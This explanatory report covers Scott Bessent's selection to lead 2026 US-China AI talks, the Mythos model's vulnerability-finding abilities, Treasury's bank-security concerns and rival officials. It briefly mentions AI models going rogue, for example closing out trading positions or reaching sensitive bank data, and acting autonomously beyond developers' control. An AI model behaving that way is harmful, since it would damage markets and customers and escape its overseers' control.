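# Scott Bessent as lead US negotiator in the 2026 AI talks with China

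## Background to the 2026 AI talks between the United States and China

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold official talks on artificial intelligence, the first of Donald Trump's second term. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, led the American side. He was already running the negotiations with China over tariffs, minerals and market access, and the AI talks grew out of them. The two governments had met about AI once before, in Geneva in 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Different people led both sides then, and the effort lapsed after Trump took office.

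American officials call the new talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, by which they mean talks about AI in general. Since September 2026 the White House has preferred "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence", and it said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Elsewhere the term usually means an AI far more capable than any human.

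### Bessent and the trade negotiators

Before joining the government, Bessent worked in investment management for 40 years and specialized in currencies and bonds, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Scott Bessent sworn in as 79th Secretary of the Department of Treasury*. From 1991 to 2000 he was managing partner of the London office of Soros Fund Management. He then ran his own hedge fund, Bessent Capital, until 2005, according to a timeline from the broadcaster KRDO, and taught economic history at Yale. He returned to Soros as chief investment officer in 2011 and left in 2015 to found Key Square Capital Management, a hedge fund that bets on broad economic trends. The Senate confirmed him as Treasury secretary 68–29 on 27 January 2025, and he took office the next day. Neither account of his career includes a post in technology or arms control.

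Bessent runs the Treasury Department, which mainly manages the government's money. Congress created it in 1789 to manage government revenue, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Treasury Department*, and it still collects taxes, produces coins and notes, pays the government's bills and borrows what the government needs. The Secretary also has a national security duty to combat economic threats and protect the financial system, which includes dealing with AI models that can break into banks. But the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI within the US government, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a July 2026 briefing on which officials in each country might handle the talks.

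Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, is negotiating with China alongside Bessent. The Trade Representative is a cabinet member who negotiates trade agreements. Greer is a lawyer who served in the Air Force's legal branch and deployed to Iraq. In Trump's first term, he was chief of staff to Trade Representative Robert Lighthizer. The USTR's *U.S. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer* describes him as deeply involved in the tariffs on China and the Phase One trade agreement that followed. The Senate confirmed him as Trade Representative in February 2025.

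Bessent's counterpart is He Lifeng (He is the surname), a vice premier of China since March 2023 and a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body of about two dozen people. According to the Asia Society, his portfolio covers finance, monetary policy, domestic commerce and trade negotiations with the United States. Before becoming vice premier, he led the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, for six years. Bessent and Greer met him in Geneva in May 2025 to calm the tariff war. That meeting was unrelated to the AI talks held in the same city a year earlier.

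### Frontier models, open weights and distillation

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos, a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at the time), had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model to the public. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls this the turning point for the effort to restart talks with China. Anthropic helped selected organisations protect their systems against attacks that use AI to find such vulnerabilities, but no Chinese institution was among them, and Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

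A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can reach a closed-weight model only through its developer, who can refuse a request or cut off a customer. Open-weight developers lose that control, and MacCarthy and Schonander point out that people can modify a downloaded model without the developer's knowledge, which makes it hard to keep the original safeguards in place. Nearly all Chinese models are open-weight, so any American proposal to limit access to powerful models would most affect how Chinese companies distribute theirs. Such a proposal is also awkward for Washington, because the United States does not restrict its own open models and the Trump administration encouraged them in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

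Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger and more expensive, model. A company can ask a rival's model a very large number of questions and train its own model to give similar answers, for much less than the original cost. In an April 2026 memo, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy alleged that Chinese actors were copying leading American models this way through "industrial-scale campaigns". The Los Angeles Times, which described the memo in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), noted that the office did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the practice. The office also complained that the copying deliberately strips out security protocols, so its objection concerned safety as well as commerce.

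### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

The first official talks came out of a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, where Biden and Xi agreed that government experts from both countries should discuss the risks of advanced AI. According to an insider's account of the Biden-era effort in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Chinese officials needed some persuading, and came round once they realised that other countries expected the two strongest powers to show leadership and that they would give up little by taking part.

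The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired the meeting for China, according to a translation of the Chinese readout by the newsletter Geopolitechs.

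Each government published its own summary, and neither announced an agreement. The Americans raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Keaten and Chan (2024) observed in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that Watson did not elaborate on the misuse. The Chinese side objected to American "restrictions and repression", in the English wording of CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing the technology. The restrictions were chiefly US export controls that limit Chinese access to advanced AI chips. The two sides affirmed little together except that AI brings both opportunities and risks, and that they would keep to what their presidents had agreed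 in California.

The talks achieved little. Rush Doshi, who worked on them for the Biden administration, told the Wall Street Journal that Beijing had limited what they could accomplish by sending its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* summarises the interview. However, technical bodies did take part. The White House listed among the Chinese participants the science ministry, the industry and information technology ministry, the planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services in China. Doshi's point still applies to the delegation's leadership, which came from a department responsible for relations with the United States.

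Analysts disagree about the American delegation's expertise. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that Washington brought technical experts who wanted a detailed conversation about extreme risks, and MacCarthy and Schonander give the same account. The Asia Society counts the American team among the generalists and thinks that the necessary expertise was "sorely lacking in Geneva". The public record is too incomplete to settle this, because the White House named only Chhabra and Center and otherwise listed departments. But neither man ran an agency that tests AI models, which is the Asia Society's main complaint.

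It is also possible that better-matched delegations would have failed anyway. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Singer agrees that lifting those controls was what motivated them. If so, the two sides had come to discuss different things, and sending more engineers would not have changed what Beijing wanted. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, saw a deeper suspicion at work: Chinese officials tend to treat any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. (He also thought that Xi and his foreign minister were sincere about the need for cooperation, but in much less of a hurry than Washington.)

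### The Lima statement and the end of the first channel

The one concrete result of the Biden-era diplomacy came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls it the first substantive joint statement by the two presidents on the security risks of AI. According to the Asia Society, it was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries as of July 2026.

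The statement's wording is narrower than some later descriptions of it. The Los Angeles Times reported an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which includes early warning and communications, but the presidents spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was also not a formal agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither government made its own restraint depend on the other's, and that they negotiated only when and where to announce it. The statement was a modest achievement, but Sullivan's defence that it showed the two governments could agree on something about AI at all seems fair.

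The channel did not last. A week after Geneva, a commentary from RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue but that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". The speaker in ChinaTalk recalls Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials mocking AI safety in the administration's early months. The State Department's envoy position also disappeared.

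The Asia Society attributes the collapse mainly to staffing. It says generalist diplomats and White House aides had run the channel, so no institution with technical knowledge and its own authority was there to continue it. That may explain why the talks were so easy to drop, but it explains less well why anyone wanted to drop them. Sullivan's account addresses that question more directly, even allowing for his interest in defending what his administration had built.

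### How the two governments agreed to new talks

The administration's attitude changed within weeks of the Mythos announcement. American and Chinese officials quietly discussed reviving an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026, officials told the Los Angeles Times. On 10 May a senior administration official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI, though its form was "yet to be determined". But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said at the time that almost no US policymakers supported formal discussions with China on governing AI, because most of them saw AI as a winner-take-all race.

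On the Chinese side, Singer points to new safety work, including tests for extreme risks at the Shanghai AI Lab. An Anthropic co-founder said the results resembled Anthropic's own. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, was warier. He said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and he cautioned Washington to go into any talks with its own interests clearly in view. The Los Angeles Times said the risk, a familiar one in dealings with Beijing, was that China would plead that it was behind and win the greater concessions.

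On 6 May, before either government had announced anything, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the United States and China were weighing official talks and that Bessent was leading the American preparations. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Arámburo, 2026, *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports*). China had not yet named a counterpart to Bessent, although Liao Min, a vice finance minister, had been taking part in the preparations.

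Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May and agreed to the AI dialogue. Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* quotes a television interview during the summit in which Bessent mentioned it. China made the formal announcement on 19 May, when Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Beijing presented it as an official outcome of the summit. Two months later, Washington had not issued a parallel statement. The Asia Society reads this as an early sign that the two bureaucracies were not equally ready. A simpler reading is that the administration was content to let Bessent speak for it, although his on-the-record remarks left the United States without its own text of what it had agreed to.

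Bessent had suggested that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but preparations ran late. By 21 July, the meetings were planned for September and China had not yet chosen its delegation, according to a Reuters story based on five anonymous sources and relayed by Quartz (2026). One source said that Beijing wanted technical engagement rather than political talks. The Americans had complained of not getting similar engagement in Geneva.

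### Dates, May to November 2026

- **6 May:** The Wall Street Journal reports that the two governments are considering AI talks, with Bessent leading for the United States.
- **14–15 May:** Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
- **19 May:** China's foreign ministry publicly confirms the agreement.
- **21 July:** Quartz relays the Reuters report that the talks will take place in September under Bessent.
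- **20 September:** Bessent and Greer meet He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).
- **24 September:** The date set for the White House summit, at which Trump and Xi agree to create an AI safety channel, as CBS News reported.
- **10 November:** Bessent previews the next summit in a New York speech, covered in ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
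- **19 November:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, as reported by Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

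## Why the task went to the Treasury Secretary

The White House does not seem to have published any order or statement appointing Bessent to lead the AI talks, and no named official has explained the choice in detail. The best-supported explanation is that the AI talks grew out of the trade negotiations, which Trump had already assigned to him. It probably also helped that the Treasury feared AI attacks on banks, that Bessent had worked to calm a dispute between the government and Anthropic, and that the people closest to the President would listen to him. No one in the government has publicly given these additional reasons, and some of the evidence for them dates from after he had the job.

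The closest thing to an official reason appeared on 16 September, four days before Bessent met He Lifeng in New York. *Scoop*, an Axios report by Curi and Caputo (2026), quoted a senior administration official who said it made sense for Bessent to lead the AI talks because he and Greer "are the point guys on China". The official spoke anonymously, four months after the press first named Bessent as the lead, so the remark may be a justification after the fact.

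Bessent drew a similar distinction himself, describing AI policy as a shared role and the economic relationship with China as his alone. He told the Economic Club of New York on 23 June that he was "one of the point people on our AI policy" and "the point person" on the economic relationship (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He did not say that either role was the reason he was chosen to lead the talks.

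### The Wall Street Journal report of 6 May

The Wall Street Journal identified Bessent as the American lead on 6 May, eight days before Trump and Xi met in Beijing. OODA Loop's *U.S. and China Pursue Guardrails to Stop AI Rivalry* reproduced the article's opening lines. Anything Bessent did on AI after 6 May therefore cannot explain why he was chosen.

The two presidents had not yet decided whether to put AI on the summit's formal agenda, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*. So Bessent was leading preparations for talks that might never have happened. He seems to have taken on AI more as an addition to the summit he was already preparing than through a formal appointment. But this is an inference, and the Journal's sources were anonymous.

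Later reporting supported the Journal's main point. In July, a Reuters story carried by ThePrint cited four sources who said Bessent would lead the American side in September. The White House, the State Department and the Treasury did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. By September, Bessent was openly speaking for the American side and told Curi and Caputo what he expected the discussions to cover.

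According to The Decoder, the topics under consideration in May were unexpected behaviour in AI models, autonomous weapons, and attacks using open-source tools by non-state actors (criminals, terrorists and others not acting for a government). A finance ministry has some interest in attacks by criminals, but autonomous weapons are far from its normal work. If the White House had looked for the department that knew most about these topics, it would probably not have chosen the Treasury.

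### The trade negotiations

The Asia Society makes the connection to trade most directly. In its July briefing, it says that Trump gave Bessent the authority to lead the trade negotiations "out of which the AI Dialogue has materialized", and that Bessent has a long-standing interest in AI. It gives these as reasons to expect him to have an important role in managing the talks, but doesn't say that they are why Trump picked him. The interest in AI is also hard to check from his career before 2025, which he spent in finance and teaching.

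Bessent's responsibility for the trade negotiations is much easier to confirm. In September 2025 he met He Lifeng in Madrid to discuss tariffs and TikTok's fate, according to Fortune's *New round of China trade talks to cover tariffs and TikTok’s fate* (2025). The two led their delegations again in Paris in March 2026, for talks that Fortune (2026) described as preparation for Trump's state visit to Beijing. The White House then expected the visit to begin on 31 March, but it took place in May.

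Because of the delay, the Mythos announcement of 7 April fell between the preparatory talks and the summit. When AI became urgent, Bessent was already preparing the economic side of the presidents' next meeting, so it would have been natural to give him AI as well. No one involved has described the decision that way, but the explanation fits the dates and requires few assumptions.

The administration continued to handle AI and trade together. Bessent and Greer spoke with He by video for more than an hour to prepare for Xi's September visit, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*. Bessent said he had pressed China to meet its commitments on rare earths and American farm products. When the same officials met in New York in September, Curi and Caputo's sources expected several hours of talks on AI, trade, rare earths and other economic matters, with a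 flexible agenda.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led the prominent AI discussions at a G20 summit in North Carolina in early September, while Bessent led the talks with Beijing, as Curi and Caputo noted. If Bessent had received the China talks because he was the administration's main voice on AI, he would probably have led the G20 discussions as well. The G20 meeting had little to do with China, so the administration seems to have divided the work according to whom the US was meeting.

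### His counterpart in Beijing

Diplomatic protocol may have favored Bessent, since governments usually match officials of similar rank. Reuters reported on 4 September, in a story carried by ThePrint, that He Lifeng is Bessent's "protocol counterpart". The two men had been negotiating since the Geneva trade talks of May 2025. An American lead from another department would have had to start with a new counterpart or negotiate with Bessent's.

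But Beijing did not treat the pairing as automatic. Reuters reported in the same story, barely two weeks before the New York meeting, that China might consider alternatives to He, such as Ding Xuexiang, the country's seventh-ranking official. In May, too, Bessent was leading for the United States before China named anyone.

Protocol therefore explains the choice of He better than the choice of Bessent. The United States chose its lead first, which made He the obvious match. If Washington had chosen its national security adviser, protocol would have favoured a different Chinese official. The existing relationship did offer convenience, and Vice Finance Minister Liao Min's role in the preparations suggests that economic officials were handling the matter on both sides from the start.

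### Mythos and the banks

The Treasury had its own reasons to worry about AI. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), summoned the heads of large American banks to Treasury headquarters. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, but Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not.

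Regulators class all of these banks as systemically important, meaning that trouble at one could spread through the financial system. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the meeting was about this kind of risk and separate from the administration's existing quarrel with Anthropic. The meeting was urgent but also somewhat opportunistic, because many of the executives were already in Washington for a gathering of the biggest lenders' advocacy group.

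The evidence for this episode is stronger than for most of Bessent's work on AI because a named official confirmed it. Kevin Hassett, the White House's national economic adviser, said on Fox News that Bessent had brought the bankers to the Treasury and gone through the cyber risks with them. His remarks appeared in a Reuters report, which Claims Journal published as *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). According to Bloomberg, Hassett also said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model's public release "until our officials have figured everything out".

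Anthropic had said that Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. In one test, the company's security team broke a browser's defences, which would let a malicious site collect a visitor's information from other sites, including the visitor's bank. Bloomberg noted that none of Anthropic's published examples involved breaking into a financial institution. But banks and their customers use the same browsers and operating systems, so the Treasury had reason to be concerned even without such an example.

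The work continued after the meeting, and by mid-May the Treasury was helping the 11 largest banks patch vulnerabilities. Bessent told CNBC that it would then help "super-regional" banks, followed by community banks, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, which is also the source for the work with the largest banks. He expected a "smooth transition" to the new capabilities, and he expected models from Google and OpenAI to make leaps similar to that of Mythos.

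Hugo Lowell of WIRED described a somewhat different worry in late July. His sources said the Treasury as a whole was focused on the risk of AI "going rogue". In their view, a model could crash the economy if it closed out trading positions, even by accident, or got into sensitive information at a bank such as Goldman Sachs. Closing out a position means ending a bet on the market, usually by selling what one holds or buying back what one has sold. Doing this on a large enough scale could move prices sharply and frighten other traders into following.

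In April the fear was that hackers would use a powerful model against the banks, whereas Lowell's sources worried that a model might do the damage without anybody intending it. Both fears overlap with topics the Journal reported for the China talks, namely attacks by non-state actors and unexpected behaviour in models. That makes the Treasury's interest in the talks more plausible than its name suggests. However, Lowell's sources were anonymous, and a report from late July cannot establish what the department was worried about in early May.

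The Treasury's staffing also fits this explanation, because its point person on AI, Luke Pettit, is the assistant secretary for financial institutions and so deals with banks. Pettit, a former Senate policy adviser, works alongside the department's chief information officer, Sam Corcos. According to Lowell's source, Pettit has been carrying out Bessent's plans at staff level while Bessent works with the White House.

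In a May analysis, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, cited Bessent's warning that attackers could use AI against American banks at scale. It argued that Chinese models would probably soon have capabilities comparable to those of Mythos. American banks would then be exposed to misuse of models the US government had no control over. Patching the banks' software would still help, but the Treasury would also have a reason to care what Chinese developers released and how, and so a reason for talks with China.

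The danger to banks could explain the choice of Bessent, and the timing fits, because he met with the bankers a month before the Journal named him. It also explains why he would have wanted the job. It is a weaker explanation for why he got it, since several other departments also had a stake in the outcome, and a stake justifies a seat in the delegation but not necessarily the lead. No official has said that bank security decided the choice.

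### Bessent's part in AI policy

Bessent also helped to repair relations between the administration and Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow the military "all lawful uses" of its software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted on limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the company was challenging the label in court.

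On 17 April, Bessent joined a meeting between Amodei and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A source familiar with Bessent's thinking said that he wanted "everyone on the same page" and saw a role for the government even though Anthropic was a private company. The Treasury was also among the agencies that had expressed interest in getting access to Anthropic's Mythos. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", and Curi and Caputo later credited Bessent with helping to cool the dispute.

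He became a contact for other companies too. Amazon took its concerns about safety at Anthropic to Bessent, even though he does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). One source said that the private sector and operators of critical infrastructure trusted him as "a sober actor". Another called him "the more reasonable actor" compared with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had been public about his disdain for Anthropic.

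Lowell reported that Bessent played "virtually no role" in the government's action against Anthropic in June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls and the company took its most powerful models offline. Amazon's approach to Bessent is compatible with that report, because he could have received a complaint and left the decision to others. Together, the two accounts describe a well-connected go-between with little formal authority over AI. In May, Bessent had told CNBC that he knew nothing about approvals of the H200, an Nvidia AI chip, and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department.

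Axios' sources said that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, believed the Treasury had become too involved in the response to AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Liz Huston, a White House spokesperson, said the two men were working closely together. The quarrel is good evidence that the Treasury's role was real, since Cairncross would have had little reason to object to a ceremonial one.

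Most of Bessent's known work on AI came too late to explain the choice. Only his meetings with the bankers and with Amodei took place before 6 May. His White House briefing on American leadership in AI, reported in IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*, came in late May. The press reported the approach from Amazon in June. That month, he also stood near Trump at a press conference on AI during the G7 summit and described himself as a point person.

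Bessent had a role in AI before the China talks, but Lowell's account suggests that the talks gave him a larger one. Lowell wrote that Bessent stepped up his involvement in AI policy ahead of Xi's September visit and the Asia-Pacific summit in November. By late July Bessent was threatening sanctions on Chinese labs over distillation, which he called "IP theft", and telling Wiles that America and its allies needed to develop their own open-weight models faster. His prominence over the summer therefore shouldn't be treated as the reason he got the job in the spring.

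### The proposal for an AI watchdog

Bessent's most ambitious work on AI is a proposal he helped to develop for a new regulator. This independent body would vet the safety of AI models and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. People familiar with the matter described the plan to Bloomberg in July and compared the new body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to a report carried by Claims Journal (2026).

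FINRA is a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. Thomas (2026) explains how such a body works in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. Firms must join, and the industry funds it. The organisation uses the industry's knowledge to write rules that have the force of law for its members, checks whether they comply and punishes violations. The SEC supervises it and can change its rules. A firm that loses a dispute can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

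An AI version would let developers help write the safety standards for their own models. According to Bloomberg's sources, the aim was to satisfy both Wall Street, which wanted less risk of cyberattacks, and Silicon Valley, which had complained about improvised government interventions. Besides imposing controls on Anthropic, the government had asked OpenAI to change its Sol model, and OpenAI made significant changes before releasing it. The sources left open what tests the body would require, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

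The idea behind the plan was already in circulation, though Bessent may have chosen it partly because he knew the tool from his career as an investor. Thomas had proposed a similar body in April, Google adopted the structure in a June policy paper, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version in July. Thomas has doubts about where Bessent's version would put the supervision. He writes that the SEC has unmatched experience with such organisations but lacks the technical expertise and the security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. He also rejects the Treasury as a supervisor because it lacks "technical adjacency" to AI.

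Reports of Bessent's involvement rely on anonymous sources. The Treasury did not immediately respond to Bloomberg, and a White House official said only that the administration was considering several proposals. In July, Wiles was reviewing the plan and Trump had not yet seen it. The White House framework that followed in August relied on voluntary cooperation with AI developers, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), whereas brokers must join FINRA. In early September, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) still described a FINRA-style body as reportedly under consideration by the administration.

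The proposal shows that Bessent was involved in domestic AI policy by the summer. It cannot explain his selection, because the first report of the proposal came more than two months after the Journal named him.

### Access to Wiles and Trump

Access to the White House matters a great deal in making AI policy under this administration. Lowell reported little coordination between agencies, and a senior White House official told him that the debate over Chinese AI was "an argument with ten sides". A negotiator who could not reach the President's inner circle might therefore make an agreement with China that the White House would not support. Chinese officials presumably noticed this risk too.

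Bessent did have that access. He took the Treasury's positions directly to Wiles, who reviewed proposals before they reached Trump and whose decisions almost always stood, according to Lowell. Axios reported that Wiles was receptive when Bessent raised the danger Mythos posed to the financial sector, and that this helped reopen communication with Anthropic. The Asia Society also describes the Treasury as close to the President and as having more institutional weight on AI than Cairncross's office.

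Others also had access. Lutnick and Cairncross took their positions directly to Wiles, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, kept a direct line to the President after leaving his post in March. Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick spent weeks debating whether to impose sanctions and trade bans on Chinese open-weight models, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Lack of access may have ruled out some officials, but access does not explain why Trump would prefer Bessent to Lutnick. Most of the evidence of access also comes from the summer. The clearest example from before 6 May is the April meeting with Amodei, which was about the government's relations with an American company.

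## The officials who could have led instead

Trump could have chosen an official who knew more about AI than Bessent. Michael Kratsios ran the White House science office. Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department employed the government's main testers of frontier models, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, helped write the President's June order on those models. The State Department had arms control negotiators, and the National Security Agency had specialists in cyberattacks. But none of them was in charge of negotiating with China, and most lacked either technical knowledge or the power to make a deal. Lutnick was the strongest alternative because his department had both technical staff and legal powers.

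### The expertise-authority gap

The Asia Society calls this problem the expertise-authority gap, meaning that the officials who understand frontier models are not the ones with power. It divides the government's work on these models into five functions: testing them, reviewing them for national security, weighing their effects on industry, conducting diplomacy and obtaining political approval. No single US agency performs all five, so any leader Trump chose would have had to rely on other departments.

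The table compares the candidates in mid-2026 and includes Bessent for reference.

| Official or body | Legal powers | Technical knowledge | Stance on China | Standing in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Kratsios, White House science office | Advises and coordinates | AI policy in general, with little work on governing frontier models | Accused a Chinese company of copying an American model, but met China's science minister | Active mainly in promoting AI |
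| Howard Lutnick, Commerce | Export controls | The government's main model testers | Middle ground | Influential, but his testing center kept losing its head |
| Sean Cairncross, National Cyber Director | Coordinates cyber policy | Cybersecurity policy, no background in AI | Hard line, especially on distillation | Helped write the June order; left in November |
| State Department arms control bureau | Arms control diplomacy | Deterrence and escalation | Concerned with strategic stability | A natural home for only part of the agenda |
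| National Security Agency | Cyber operations and intelligence | Strong, mostly classified | Gathers intelligence on foreign powers | Great weight, but awkward in opening talks |
| Scott Bessent, Treasury | Sanctions and financial policy | Small staff that mainly knows banking | Threatened sanctions over distillation while negotiating on trade | Trump's lead on trade with China |

Bessent was already leading the preparations by 6 May, so later events can't explain why Trump passed over the other officials, though they can show how well those officials would have done.

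### Michael Kratsios

Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the President and cannot order a company to do anything. He has concentrated on promoting AI and contributed to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to the Asia Society. He is close to Jacob Helberg, an undersecretary of state whose Pax Silica initiative aims to secure the supply chain for American AI data centers. The Asia Society considers both men possible participants in the talks, but neither seems to have put much effort into governing frontier models.

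Kratsios had a Chinese counterpart who worked on technology. In early September he met Yin Hejun, China's science minister, at a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina and called the meeting "great", Laurie Chen of Reuters reported. Bessent described his own exchanges on AI with Chinese officials at that week's G20 finance meeting as "limited". Kratsios had also been critical of China, accusing the Chinese company Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic's Fable model to help create its own K3.

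He could plausibly have led an exchange between scientists. But if China had asked for an economic concession in return for cooperation, he would have had to refer the request to someone else, quite possibly Bessent.

### Howard Lutnick and the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department came closest to having both expertise and authority. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the government, according to the Asia Society. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can't license a model or block its release.

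Lutnick could do much more than CAISI, as the June export controls on Anthropic showed. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the controls restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards against dangerous requests, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The government feared that foreign adversaries or non-state actors could get around Fable's safeguards. Commerce had in effect taken a model off the market, though it had no general power to approve AI models. The government later lifted the controls on Fable.

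CAISI had three heads in about three months. In April the White House pushed out the first, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. Commerce then chose Chris Fall, a former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned abruptly in July after weeks of trying to get Anthropic to strengthen Fable's protection against jailbreaks, and Arvind Raman became acting director, according to WIRED. In June, administration officials also reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations.

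Of these changes, only Burns's removal and replacement came before the press named Bessent as the lead. The White House had just dismissed Burns, its chief model tester, over his former employer, so it was unlikely to build a delegation around his office at Commerce.

WIRED placed Lutnick somewhere in the middle of the administration's debate on China. When Moonshot's K3 caused alarm in July, he wrote that his team had found it weaker than leading American models on key tests. He also considered ways to encourage American labs to develop open-weight models. Public comparisons of Chinese and American models could make CAISI's staff less welcome in Beijing. The Asia Society thinks the talks need CAISI's expertise, but that the center would be a politically awkward formal counterpart because it is linked to "sometimes politicized" assessments of Chinese models.

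Lutnick was also responsible for the chip export controls that the Chinese side had complained about most in Geneva. If he had led, Chinese officials might have taken it as an invitation to make chips the main subject again. MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the AI talks. But a trade negotiator may not avoid this problem either, since he is used to bargaining over several economic disputes together.

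### Sean Cairncross and the executive order of 2 June

Cairncross led the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government. The Asia Society says the office made "a major power play" to become the lead agency on frontier models. The office had a large part in drafting the AI executive order that Trump signed on 2 June.

The order created a voluntary process for the government to test some models before their release. National security agencies, working with CAISI, set a classified benchmark for a model's cyber capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing programs to exploit them. If a model meets the benchmark, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government encourages its developer to provide access for classified testing up to 30 days before release. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had intervened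 at the last minute to weaken some of the regulatory provisions, according to WIRED.

MacCarthy and Schonander think the order gave the administration something to bring to talks with China. It gave negotiators only a little. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Chen that the Chinese side worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough, and a voluntary scheme offers limited reassurance. By early September, the government had not released its review criteria. Because the benchmark is classified, American negotiators may also be unable to tell their counterparts how the United States decides which models are dangerous.

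Cairncross's qualifications were mixed. WIRED described him as a former campaign lawyer with no experience in technology or AI, though current and former staff credited him with grappling with the hard security problems. According to Axios, he had relevant experience working with the intelligence community, dealing with cyber threats at the Republican National Committee and representing the White House chief of staff on National Security Council committees during Trump's first term. He also held technical meetings with Anthropic's leaders after the June export controls. He took a harder line on China than Lutnick and concentrated on stopping distillation.

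The Asia Society's main objection to his office is that cybersecurity is only part of the problem. A cyber office normally deals with network defence, ransomware and state-backed hackers, but frontier models might also help someone make a biological weapon or behave autonomously in ways their developers cannot control.

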